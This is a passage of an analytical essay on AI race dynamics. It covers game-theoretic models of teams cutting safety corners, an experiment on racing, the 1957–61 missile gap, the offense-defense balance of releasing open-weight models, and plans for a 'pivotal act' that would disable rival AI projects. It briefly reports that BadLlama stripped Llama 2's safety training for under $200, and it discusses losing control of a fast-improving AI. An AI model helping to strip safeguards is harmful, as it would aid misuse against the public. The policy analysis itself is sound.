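In the simplest version, n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, where e is the enmity between teams, so its expected payoff rises by εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its risk of disaster is now higher by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster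 is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at μ = 2:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

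More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk here. More information about where the teams stand also raises it, which surprised the three researchers. A team has more reason to gamble if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

However, adding teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four opponents than one. Teams that know everyone's capability can also be safer than teams that know only their own if enmity and μ are both low.

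If progress is slow and defense is strong, a country can recover from losing the race, so enmity (e) should be low. But teams choose their precautions based on what they believe about losing. With two teams that know each other's capability and μ = 2, the risk is 5% at e = 0.1 and 42% at e = 1. If both teams believe that losing would be fatal when it would really be mild, they run a 42% risk when the real stakes justify only 5%. These percentages are only illustrations. A slow takeoff would also give developers more chances to notice and correct a failure, whereas in the model the first AI determines the whole outcome.

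### An experiment on falling behind

Real people may not calculate this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put pairs of participants into a simple race. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

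A player who won or tied risked a setback. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers expected people to play more safely when this maximum was higher, and expected each person's general attitude to risk, measured separately, to predict their choices.

Contrary to both predictions, unsafe play did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% groups, and attitudes to risk did not predict it. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. When a player was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

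The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often if both sides had just played Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and 0.113). If a player had just played Unsafe, being ahead made them slightly more likely to choose it again, according to the estimates.

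These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, so they still need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The setting also differs from real AI development because a reckless player endangered only themselves. Still, the copying result matches what Jervis's spiral model predicts.

### Racing where takeoff is fast

If racing gains nothing in a slow takeoff, the case for it depends on a fast one. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing fails in a fast takeoff too. They accept two assumptions that they think any argument for racing needs: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They then ask what else these assumptions imply.

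Rivals would see the leader's project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. The leader would also be more likely to lose control of its AI, because only very rapid improvement could outrun every other military and AI project, and that speed leaves little time to develop new methods of control. If the leader kept control, a few officials or executives would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a country that raced to defend democracy could lose its own.

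Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever q is above one-ninth, about 11%.

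This is why they think a treaty could work even if verification were far from perfect. But how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back depends heavily on how bad it is to hold back alone. In their example, holding back alone has a payoff of 0, only one point worse than when both race. If that payoff were −20, a state would need to be about 72% sure its rival would hold back. A government that thinks a rival's victory means permanent subjugation might well choose a payoff that low.

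*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND report, models the race without assuming how large the danger is. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach human-level AI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one-half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

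If its rival keeps to the normal pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. That gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but the country also loses c by accelerating. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, mutual restraint is stable, and the problem is to build enough trust to reach it.

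For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, accelerating is worth 0.25 × 80 = 20, so restraint is stable only if the loss from the added danger is more than 20. In a slow takeoff with strong defense, B might be 90, because the second country soon has nearly everything the first has. Accelerating is then worth only 2.5. Slow progress may also reduce the added danger, but any loss above 2.5 is now enough to make racing a mistake.

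Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as independent, which they list as a limitation. Katzke and Futerman's best point is that the two are connected, because the prize is large only if AI improves very fast, and very fast improvement makes AI harder to control. A government that expects a large prize (A − B) should therefore also expect a large danger (c). Racing in a fast takeoff makes most sense for a responsible leader with a long lead, who can slow down near the end without losing. Katzke and Futerman doubt that rivals would leave such a leader alone. They think a rival would refrain from attacking only if the race were close enough for it to hope to win. In that case the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

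### Replies from supporters of racing

Supporters of racing often say that a lead gives a team time for safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this. When teams know one another's capability, the leader's level of safety equals its margin over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of complete safety. A margin of 0.5 allows half safety at full enmity (e = 1) and complete safety at e = 0.5. A larger lead therefore allows more safety, but halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead.

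The extra time also matters less in a slow takeoff, because adding three months to a ten-year takeoff increases the time for safety work by only 2.5%. Racing can also prompt rivals to race, which can erase the lead it created.

A harder objection to answer is that the rival may race anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that would hit both sides drops out of each side's decision, leaving the fear that the other will win the race. In Abraham and colleagues' model, this is true if the rival has already accelerated. Both countries then suffer the shared harm c whatever the second one does, so c cancels out and accelerating is always the better response.

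But the benefit of responding is again (0.5 − x)(A − B), which was 20 in the fast example and 2.5 in the slow one. Abraham and colleagues mention, but do not model, the possibility that a second racer adds to the danger. Even a small increase in danger could outweigh a benefit of 2.5. In a slow takeoff, a country facing a racing rival can also respond by copying the rival's advances, adopting them more widely and strengthening its defenses.

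Slow progress also gives restraint more chances to take hold. In a repeated version of their game, Abraham and colleagues let each round end without human-level AI with probability p. During those rounds, a country earns C if both keep to the normal pace and F if it alone accelerates. Restraint is stable if

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With the earlier values, in which accelerating is worth 20, and with c at 10, the normal pace has to earn 10 more per round than accelerating if p is 0.5, but only about 1.1 more if p is 0.9. The smaller gap helps only if the normal pace earns more in the meantime. If customers and investors reward whoever moves fastest, F exceeds C, and a long race gives countries and companies a reason to accelerate every year. Two countries can still restrain each other by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does, but only if they can detect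 a breach.

The most direct challenge is that a slow takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage. Sytsma cites the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued in 2019 that a country thirty years ahead of the world in technology could have dominated it at many points in history. If AI made progress ten times faster, a three-year lead would be worth thirty years at the old pace. If it made progress a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough. A project that kept its discoveries secret could therefore pull away even if progress were continuous.

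Critics replied that secrecy is expensive because a project that refuses to sell its discoveries gives up income, while its competitors trade with one another and reinvest the profits. If AI makes the economy grow very fast, even a wealthy backer could look poor within three years. They also argued that a company thirty years ahead is much less powerful than a country with the same lead.

Kokotajlo's side can answer some of this. A company can sell access to a model without revealing how it works, much as search companies earn money from secret methods. A government could tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project. The critics' argument therefore applies more strongly to a private company than to a major power.

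This dispute is partly about what "slow" means. Even smooth progress is fast compared with any likely lead if it runs at ten or a hundred times the historical rate. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore a good reason not to call a takeoff slow just because it has no sudden jump. But the argument does not support racing if AI takes decades to go far beyond human researchers and the leader is only a few months ahead. The comparison with the past is also weakest where defense is strong, because before nuclear weapons, a country with much better technology could often conquer its neighbors without risking its own cities.

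### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The United States once raced to close a missile gap with the Soviet Union that did not exist. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental nuclear missile. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts had few ways to check, and they based their forecasts mainly on what Soviet industry could build if it tried.

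In August 1958 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies, concluded that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. Politicians and journalists began to talk about a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

In September 1961, a new estimate based on satellite photographs put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Even that was too high, as the Soviets appear to have had only about four operational missiles. The United States already had several dozen, as well as missiles on submarines and a far larger bomber force.

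By then the American buildup had its own momentum. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the administration still sped up its missile programs. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

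The lead gave the United States little control over the Soviet Union. The United States could not use it to disarm the Soviets, because even a few surviving Soviet weapons could destroy American cities. Historians commonly count the imbalance among Khrushchev's reasons for putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

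Defenders of the buildup can argue that Washington had to plan for the worst while it lacked good evidence, and that Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake. That is a fair defense of the decisions made in 1958, but a weaker one of continuing the programs after 1961, when the evidence had changed.

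## Releasing frontier models openly when attack is easier than defense

A government or company that expects to gain little from leading in AI may prefer to share its models. An open-weight release lets a hospital, a small firm or a foreign ministry run advanced AI without depending on a few suppliers. But if attack is easier than defense, the release may also give attackers new capabilities before anyone can protect their targets.

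A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use, ban customers and withdraw the model. It gives up these controls when it publishes the weights. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, and users can retrain them to stop refusing. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

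Some newer safeguards are harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left text about dangerous biology out of the training data so that the model would learn less about it. Their models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, but could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Hacking skill is probably harder to leave out because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

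Attackers and defenders get an open model on the same day, but defenders usually take longer to put it to use. To close a security flaw, a hospital has to wait for its supplier's fix, check that the fix doesn't disable its scanners, and install it on every machine. In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool, apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency, that exploited the flaw. In May, two months after the fix was released, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts.

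### The case for open release where defense is strong

Open models can help defenders more in software that updates itself. Volunteers maintain much of the code the internet runs on, and with an open model they can search that code for flaws without paying a supplier. A bank can run the model on its own machines and keep its code private. A browser maker that finds a flaw this way can repair most users' copies within days.

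Even strong critics of open release accept part of this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that frequently updated software such as Chrome can be fairly resilient. They would spread a technology widely if it favors defense, and restrict it if it favors offense and could cause a catastrophe. Many supporters of open weights could accept that rule, but the two sides disagree about which AI capabilities favor defense.

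Open release also lets outsiders check a developer's work and makes it harder for a few companies to decide who benefits from AI, which was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that developers can more easily fool themselves about an AI's safety than about its abilities, because feedback on abilities is more objective. Outside reviewers might therefore improve safety work more than they speed up everything else. But a developer can get much of this benefit without publishing weights, by sharing its safety methods and inviting outside researchers in, both of which Bostrom favors.

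### Bostrom on openness near the end of a race

Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work on whether openness in AI is desirable. He defined openness broadly, as the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. In the near term he expected almost any increase in openness to do good, mainly because free software spreads useful technology faster.

He was more worried about the last stage before superintelligence. If every team has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more teams will be close to the frontier. If making an AI controllable takes six months of extra work after the AI is ready, a team that is a year ahead can do the work and still be first, but a team with rivals a few weeks behind has to skip it or give up the lead. The more rivals there are, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without safeguards. The same problem arises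 if safety makes an AI less effective. A team far in front could accept an AI that runs a hundred times slower, but a team in a close race probably could not.

This matters most if a responsible leader has a long lead, because open release takes away time the leader would have used well. If the lead is only a few weeks, the leader could not have paused for six months anyway. Bostrom's conclusion also depends on openness making the race closer. In Gan's model, an ideal form of openness slows the race instead.

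Bostrom also considers what happens if offense has a lasting advantage. If biotechnology made it cheap to build a destructive microorganism but extremely expensive to protect against one, the chance of avoiding disaster would fall as more independent groups acquired the technology. If each group had a 0.1% chance per year of releasing the organism, by accident or on purpose, the yearly risk would be about 1% with ten groups and about 63% with a thousand.

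Bostrom doubts the reply that many AI systems of similar strength would hold one another in check. Open development makes it easier for laboratories to build on the same code, so their systems might all share a flaw. Having many AIs also wouldn't guarantee that any of them acted in people's interests.

His analysis allows for openness early on. If dangerous AI is still far away, whatever a developer publishes today will probably have spread by the time it arrives anyway, so a project could start open and close later. But a developer that can close at any time has not credibly promised to share the benefits, and such a promise is one of the main reasons to favor openness.

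### When both sides get better tools

An open release improves attackers' and defenders' tools at the same time. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict. It counts better automated tools for finding software flaws as one such investment.

Their model concerns zero-days, flaws that a program's makers and users don't yet know about. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and each side searches independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, a share of (N − D)/N. The expected number of usable flaws is therefore:

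Usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.4 |

In the first four rows, both sides improve equally. Equal improvement helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws. After that it helps the defender, who leaves fewer flaws for the attacker to find. An open release could therefore be harmful while the tools are mediocre but beneficial once they are excellent. In the fifth row, only attackers adopt the new tool, which is worse than any of the equal cases. In the last row, defenders get the tool first.

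*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the same point about organizations that are slow to modernize. Defenders' eventual advantage depends on companies paying for better security. If companies invest nothing, an attacker who invests a little gains the advantage instead.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out two things that matter for open release, one that helps defenders and one that helps attackers. Attackers and defenders who use the same AI model will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favors the defender. But they also treat a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, and operators of power grids and water systems may leave known flaws unrepaired for years. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this happens because some machines cannot stop running, some suppliers have gone out of business, and some equipment works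 only with old software.

More investment doesn't always end up favoring defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the counterexample of missile attacks on a warship. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, then on average three of ten missiles get through, and 30 of a hundred. The ship could change this only by filling the air around it with interceptors, which would get in one another's way.

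They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. For defense to win, defenders would have to cover nearly every agent that an attacker could make, and nobody has shown that this is possible. Even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker one, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offense already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

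A single verdict on whether AI favors offense therefore does little to help decide whether to release a model openly. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that even within cybersecurity, people use "offense-defense balance" to mean how tempting it is to attack, how much attackers spend relative to defenders, how much damage is done, or how difficult the work is. The most useful figure for a decision about open release is the extra damage that attackers could do in a particular field before defenders there catch up.

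### A ratio for attackers and defenders in cybersecurity

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an organization that has to protect several points of entry, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. His "arms race ratio" compares how much one more unit of AI investment helps the attacker with how much it helps the defender. Before either side has invested in AI, the ratio is:

R₀ = αN^ρ / [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))]

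Below 1, extra investment helps the defender more, and above 1 it helps the attacker more. The six quantities are:

- α is how much AI strengthens attacks.
- N is the number of points of entry.
- δ₀ is how effective the defender's AI is.
- s is the breadth of warning signals the defender collects, such as records of unusual logins.
- γ is how far a warning at one point helps to detect attacks at the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).
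- ρ is how thinly the defender's ability to process warnings spreads as N grows, from 0 (no thinning) to 1 (the same capacity divided among all the points).

Suppose α is 1, δ₀s is 2, N is 10 and ρ is 1. If the defender doesn't connect its warnings (γ = 0), the ratio is 5, which strongly favors the attacker. The ratio falls to 0.91 at γ = 0.5 and to 0.5 at γ = 1. When γ and ρ are both 1, the ratio doesn't depend on N, so the attacker gains nothing from having more places to try.

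An open release can raise both α and δ₀. If it doubles both, the ratio doesn't change. If attackers adopt the model and defenders don't, only α doubles, and a ratio of 0.91 becomes 1.82. So whether a release backfires can depend on how quickly each side adopts the model, even if the model is equally useful to both.

Organizations could also pool their warnings, which would reveal attack campaigns that no single victim can see. Bono expects companies to share too little, because the one that shares bears the cost while others get most of the benefit. A government that wants to make open release safer could start by paying for this sharing.

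The ratio is a limited guide to policy. Bono has no data, so nobody knows the real values of the six quantities. A defender who starts with a ratio below 1 can still lose, because the ratio rises as the defender invests more and gives attackers more defenses to work around. Shared warnings also can't stop the first stage of a supply-chain attack, in which a hacked supplier automatically passes the intrusion on to its customers.

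### How much danger a release adds

Supporters of open release object that critics often blame open models for dangers that existed already. If a search engine gives the same instructions, withholding the model prevents little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a test of marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds to what people could do without it. An analyst has to:

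1. Say who would attack whom, and how.
2. Estimate the risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Give evidence of how much open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

They applied the test to earlier studies of misuse and found them insufficient to establish the marginal risk. That is a reasonable criticism of vague warnings, but it doesn't show that the risk was small.

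The best experimental evidence on biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), which randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks imitated the steps needed to produce a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

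This is real evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could easily turn a novice into a virologist. But the percentages represent only about four of 77 people and five of 76. With numbers that small, a rough 95% range for AI's effect runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the completion rate. The AI group also did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

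The trial left out people with some training, who might gain more from AI than novices do. It also compared AI with no AI, while a developer choosing how to release a model needs to compare an open model with a restricted one. Better models than the ones it tested were available by the time the results appeared, and no comparable laboratory trial seems to have been done with the models of 2026.

The marginal-risk test can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases, because each open model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases each increase the risk by 10%, each may look acceptable, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. Developers should therefore also compare the risk after releasing a new model with the risk at a fixed earlier date, especially since they cannot undo any of the releases.

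### How long defenders have

If one developer keeps its model closed, another may soon release a similar one openly. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated this delay using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points.

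Individual models can be further behind. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch's table. That is above GPT-5, then eight months old, but below Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. The uncertainty range for its score is about 11 points wide, which is more than the average gap.

The lag also depends on the test. On a visual test about assembling furniture, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at about seven months. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't tune their models for, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index, the real lag may be closer to eight months. The post also warns that tests can overstate the gap, because some companies that host open models run them badly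 and make them look weaker than they are.

The lag tells a planner how long defenders will be exposed. Let P be the number of months defenders need to prepare, counted from the day they first get access to a new capability. Let L be the number of months until an open model offers the same capability to everyone. Then:

Exposure = P − L, or zero if L is larger than P

If defenders need nine months and open models follow in four, exposure lasts five months. The nine months is an assumption for the sake of the example. Preparation time varies far more between fields than the lag does:

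| Time defenders need | Leader releases openly at once | Open models follow in 4 months | Open models follow in 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 months | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 years | 60 | 56 | 52 |

The table also shows how much one developer's choice matters. When defenders need nine months to prepare, exposure lasts nine months if the leader publishes its weights at once and five if it keeps the model closed. The leader's decision therefore accounts for four months of exposure, and only faster defenders or slower followers can remove the other five.

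Those four months matter more than they seem to, because defenses are weakest at the start. Suppose defenders secure systems at a steady rate and finish in nine months. If the open model is released immediately, the average system is exposed for 4.5 months. If it is released four months later, five-ninths of the systems are still unprotected, and those are exposed for 2.5 months on average. The average across all systems is then about 1.4 months, which is 69% less. If securing every system took five years, the same delay would reduce exposure by only 13%.

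Delay is therefore most useful for software that people can repair within months. It helps much less with power grids, and hardly at all with a pathogen with no defense in sight. In that case, a restriction works only if every capable developer follows it for as long as the danger lasts.

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington is neglecting this problem. On the Council's podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026), he put Chinese developers about eight months behind the American frontier. Even if the gap were 15 months, he said, China would soon have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. He expects a Chinese company to release it as an open-weight model, as Chinese companies have done with earlier models, which would make it available to every criminal group. He would therefore consider loosening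 chip controls in return for an agreement with China against the spread of dangerous models. His forecast assumes that Beijing would allow the release even though Chinese banks and hospitals would be exposed too.

### Restricting models where defense is strong

Someone who assumes that attackers always have the advantage can make the opposite mistake and restrict models that defenders need. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, suppose both sides' tools find nine of the ten flaws. On average, attackers then find 0.9 flaws that defenders have missed. A restriction that limits both sides to finding five raises that number to 2.5. If it limits only the defenders, because criminals use stolen or foreign models, the number rises to 4.5.

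The United States made a similar mistake with encryption, which mostly protects people. In the 1990s its export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, so American companies built weaker versions of their products for foreign customers. The government dropped most of these rules by 2000, but many web servers continued to support the weak settings. In 2015 researchers described two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that could trick modern browsers and servers into using those settings, so the old restriction was still harming defenders.

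Restricting AI has other drawbacks where defense is strong. It leaves more power with the companies that control access, and it pushes poorer users toward whichever country does publish its models. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, would rather strengthen society's defenses than limit who can have a model. In the earlier worked example, open release did best in the regime with a short lead, slow takeoff and strong defense. A government that kept every model closed in that regime would give up most or all of the benefit.

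Developers could decide model by model, openly releasing those that add little to an attacker's abilities and holding back those that do well on tests of hacking or dangerous biology. This works only if the tests can find dangerous abilities before release, including abilities that would appear if a user retrained the model.

### Giving defenders access first

A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with the people who repair software. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety rules. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the restrictions over time through a program called Daybreak.

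Early access shortens exposure by letting defenders start preparing sooner. If they need nine months to prepare and open models follow four months after the public release, getting the model three months before the public cuts exposure from five months to two. Rival developers might also take longer to catch up, since they have less chance to imitate a model they can't use. But if they are making the same advances independently, restricted access won't slow them down, and the three-month head start may shrink or disappear.

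Staged access still requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. Mallaby complains that the American government has made such decisions arbitrarily. By his account, it held back Mythos, allowed a broader release and then told Anthropic to withdraw it. He says it did not restrict an OpenAI model that was also quite good at hacking. He would prefer a federal agency that tests every frontier model before release, as regulators do with medicines.

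Small organizations are a harder problem. A large bank has engineers who can use an advanced model the day they get it, while a town's water utility may have nobody who can. If early access goes only to banks and browser makers, it mainly helps organizations that would have repaired their systems quickly anyway.

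## Acting to stop rival projects without a decisive advantage

A developer can restrict access to its own models, but that doesn't stop rivals from building equally dangerous ones. Some people who work on AI safety have therefore argued that the first group to build a powerful AI it can control should use that AI to shut down every other project.

Strictly, a pivotal act is any action that improves humanity's long-term prospects so much that the problem is no longer the same. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% would be well worth doing, but it wouldn't be pivotal. The usual example is disabling all rival projects by force, which is likely to backfire if the group attempting it lacks a decisive advantage.

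### What the leader would have to achieve

The leader has to disable every serious rival, keep them disabled, survive their retaliation and keep its own AI under control. A partial advantage may be enough for one or two of these, but rarely for all four.

Disabling every rival is much harder than disabling most of them. If there are five rivals and the leader has a 90% chance of stopping each, independently of the others, it has only a 59% chance of stopping all five. The leader also can't stop a project it doesn't know about. A rival that escapes has proof that the leader is hostile and a strong reason to hurry.

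Keeping rivals disabled could take decades, because their researchers retain their knowledge and their governments can buy or build new computers. The leader has to keep finding new projects while its targets get better at hiding them. A six-month lead is too short for this unless the leader can turn it into a permanent advantage.

Whether a rival can retaliate depends on what kind of superiority the leader has. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue adversaries but leaves nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive advantage. A state with subnuclear dominance might easily wreck a rival's AI program but then lose its own cities to nuclear retaliation. In an interview with Rodriguez, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said that AI could give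 a state unrivalled power to coerce others if it undermines nuclear deterrence, but they treated whether AI will undermine deterrence as the open question.

The leader's own AI may be the hardest part of stopping rivals. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI takes a great deal of power, so no AI that could do it would be safe merely because it was weak. A leader only slightly ahead has had little time to test such an AI, and must either rely on it anyway or miss the chance to act.

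The leader has to meet all four requirements. If it has an 80% chance of meeting each one once it has met the ones before, its overall chance is 41%. At 90% each, it is 66%.

### How likely success has to be

Let S be the value of success, F the value of failure and W the value of waiting. If p is the chance of success, acting is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. It beats waiting only if:

p > (W − F) / (S − F)

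As a hypothetical example, suppose success gives an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, waiting gives 50% and failure gives 10%. Acting is then better than waiting only if the chance of success, p, exceeds 40 ÷ 70, or about 57%. To reach that, the leader needs about an 87% chance of meeting each of the four requirements.

If rivals can rebuild in secret, so that disabling them is worth only 60, the threshold rises to 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. In this case p covers only the other three requirements, and each needs about a 93% chance of being met. If rivals can rebuild so fast that success is worth no more than 50, acting is a mistake even if it is certain to succeed.

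The value of waiting, W, is the easiest figure to get wrong, because waiting includes everything else the leader could do, such as negotiating, strengthening defenses or using its lead for safety work. Someone who takes waiting to mean doing nothing might set W at 20 instead of 50, which would lower the threshold in the first example from 57% to 14%.

Waiting can also preserve the option of acting later. A leader with a 60% chance of success today gets 52 by acting now and 50 by never acting. If its chance would rise to 90% in six months, it would get 73 by acting then, but if a rival catches up in the meantime, it would get only 30. With these values, waiting six months is better than acting now if the leader has more than about a 51% chance of keeping its advantage.

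### What would tempt a government to attack

Governments might try to stop rivals whether or not anyone has a decisive advantage. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when the race might lead one state to attack another to prevent a shift in power. RAND later published a revised version, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes at length in his newsletter (*Import AI 430*, 2025). It names four variables:

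1. What kind of shift in power leaders expect.
2. How well the available ways of preventing it would work.
3. What those would cost.
4. How inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is, including the chance that a stronger rival will make extreme demands.

These variables fit the threshold formula. A government that expects a large, permanent shift in power and thinks conflict is coming anyway will see little value in waiting. One that thinks an attack would work will overlook much of the risk, and one that expects only a mild response will find failure tolerable.

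Burdette and Demelash find the danger highest when leaders believe that human-level AI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. These beliefs can be dangerous even if they are false, because a government that mistakes a modest lead for a decisive one could attack with little chance of success.

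They think war is unlikely, but that an attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. One possible explanation is that a state with a monopoly has better means of attack and more confidence that it can escape retaliation, even though the state that is behind has more to fear.

RAND's crisis exercises give some support to the point about beliefs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought human-level AI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even though it would have required bypassing the US government's usual procedures. Officials facing a real nuclear power might be more careful than participants in an exercise.

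Clark points out that explaining to leaders how powerful AI might become could help them prepare for it but also make them more willing to attack. The RAND paper's remedy, dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centers, avoids this problem because it makes an attack less rewarding whatever leaders believe.

### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch argues that a company does harm simply by planning to shut down its competitors by force. Employees move between companies, so competitors would probably learn of the plan. They would fear for their property and even their safety, and race to get powerful AI first. The plan would also attract employees who are comfortable treating outsiders as enemies, which makes it harder for them to trust one another. If the company got powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone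 could stop them.

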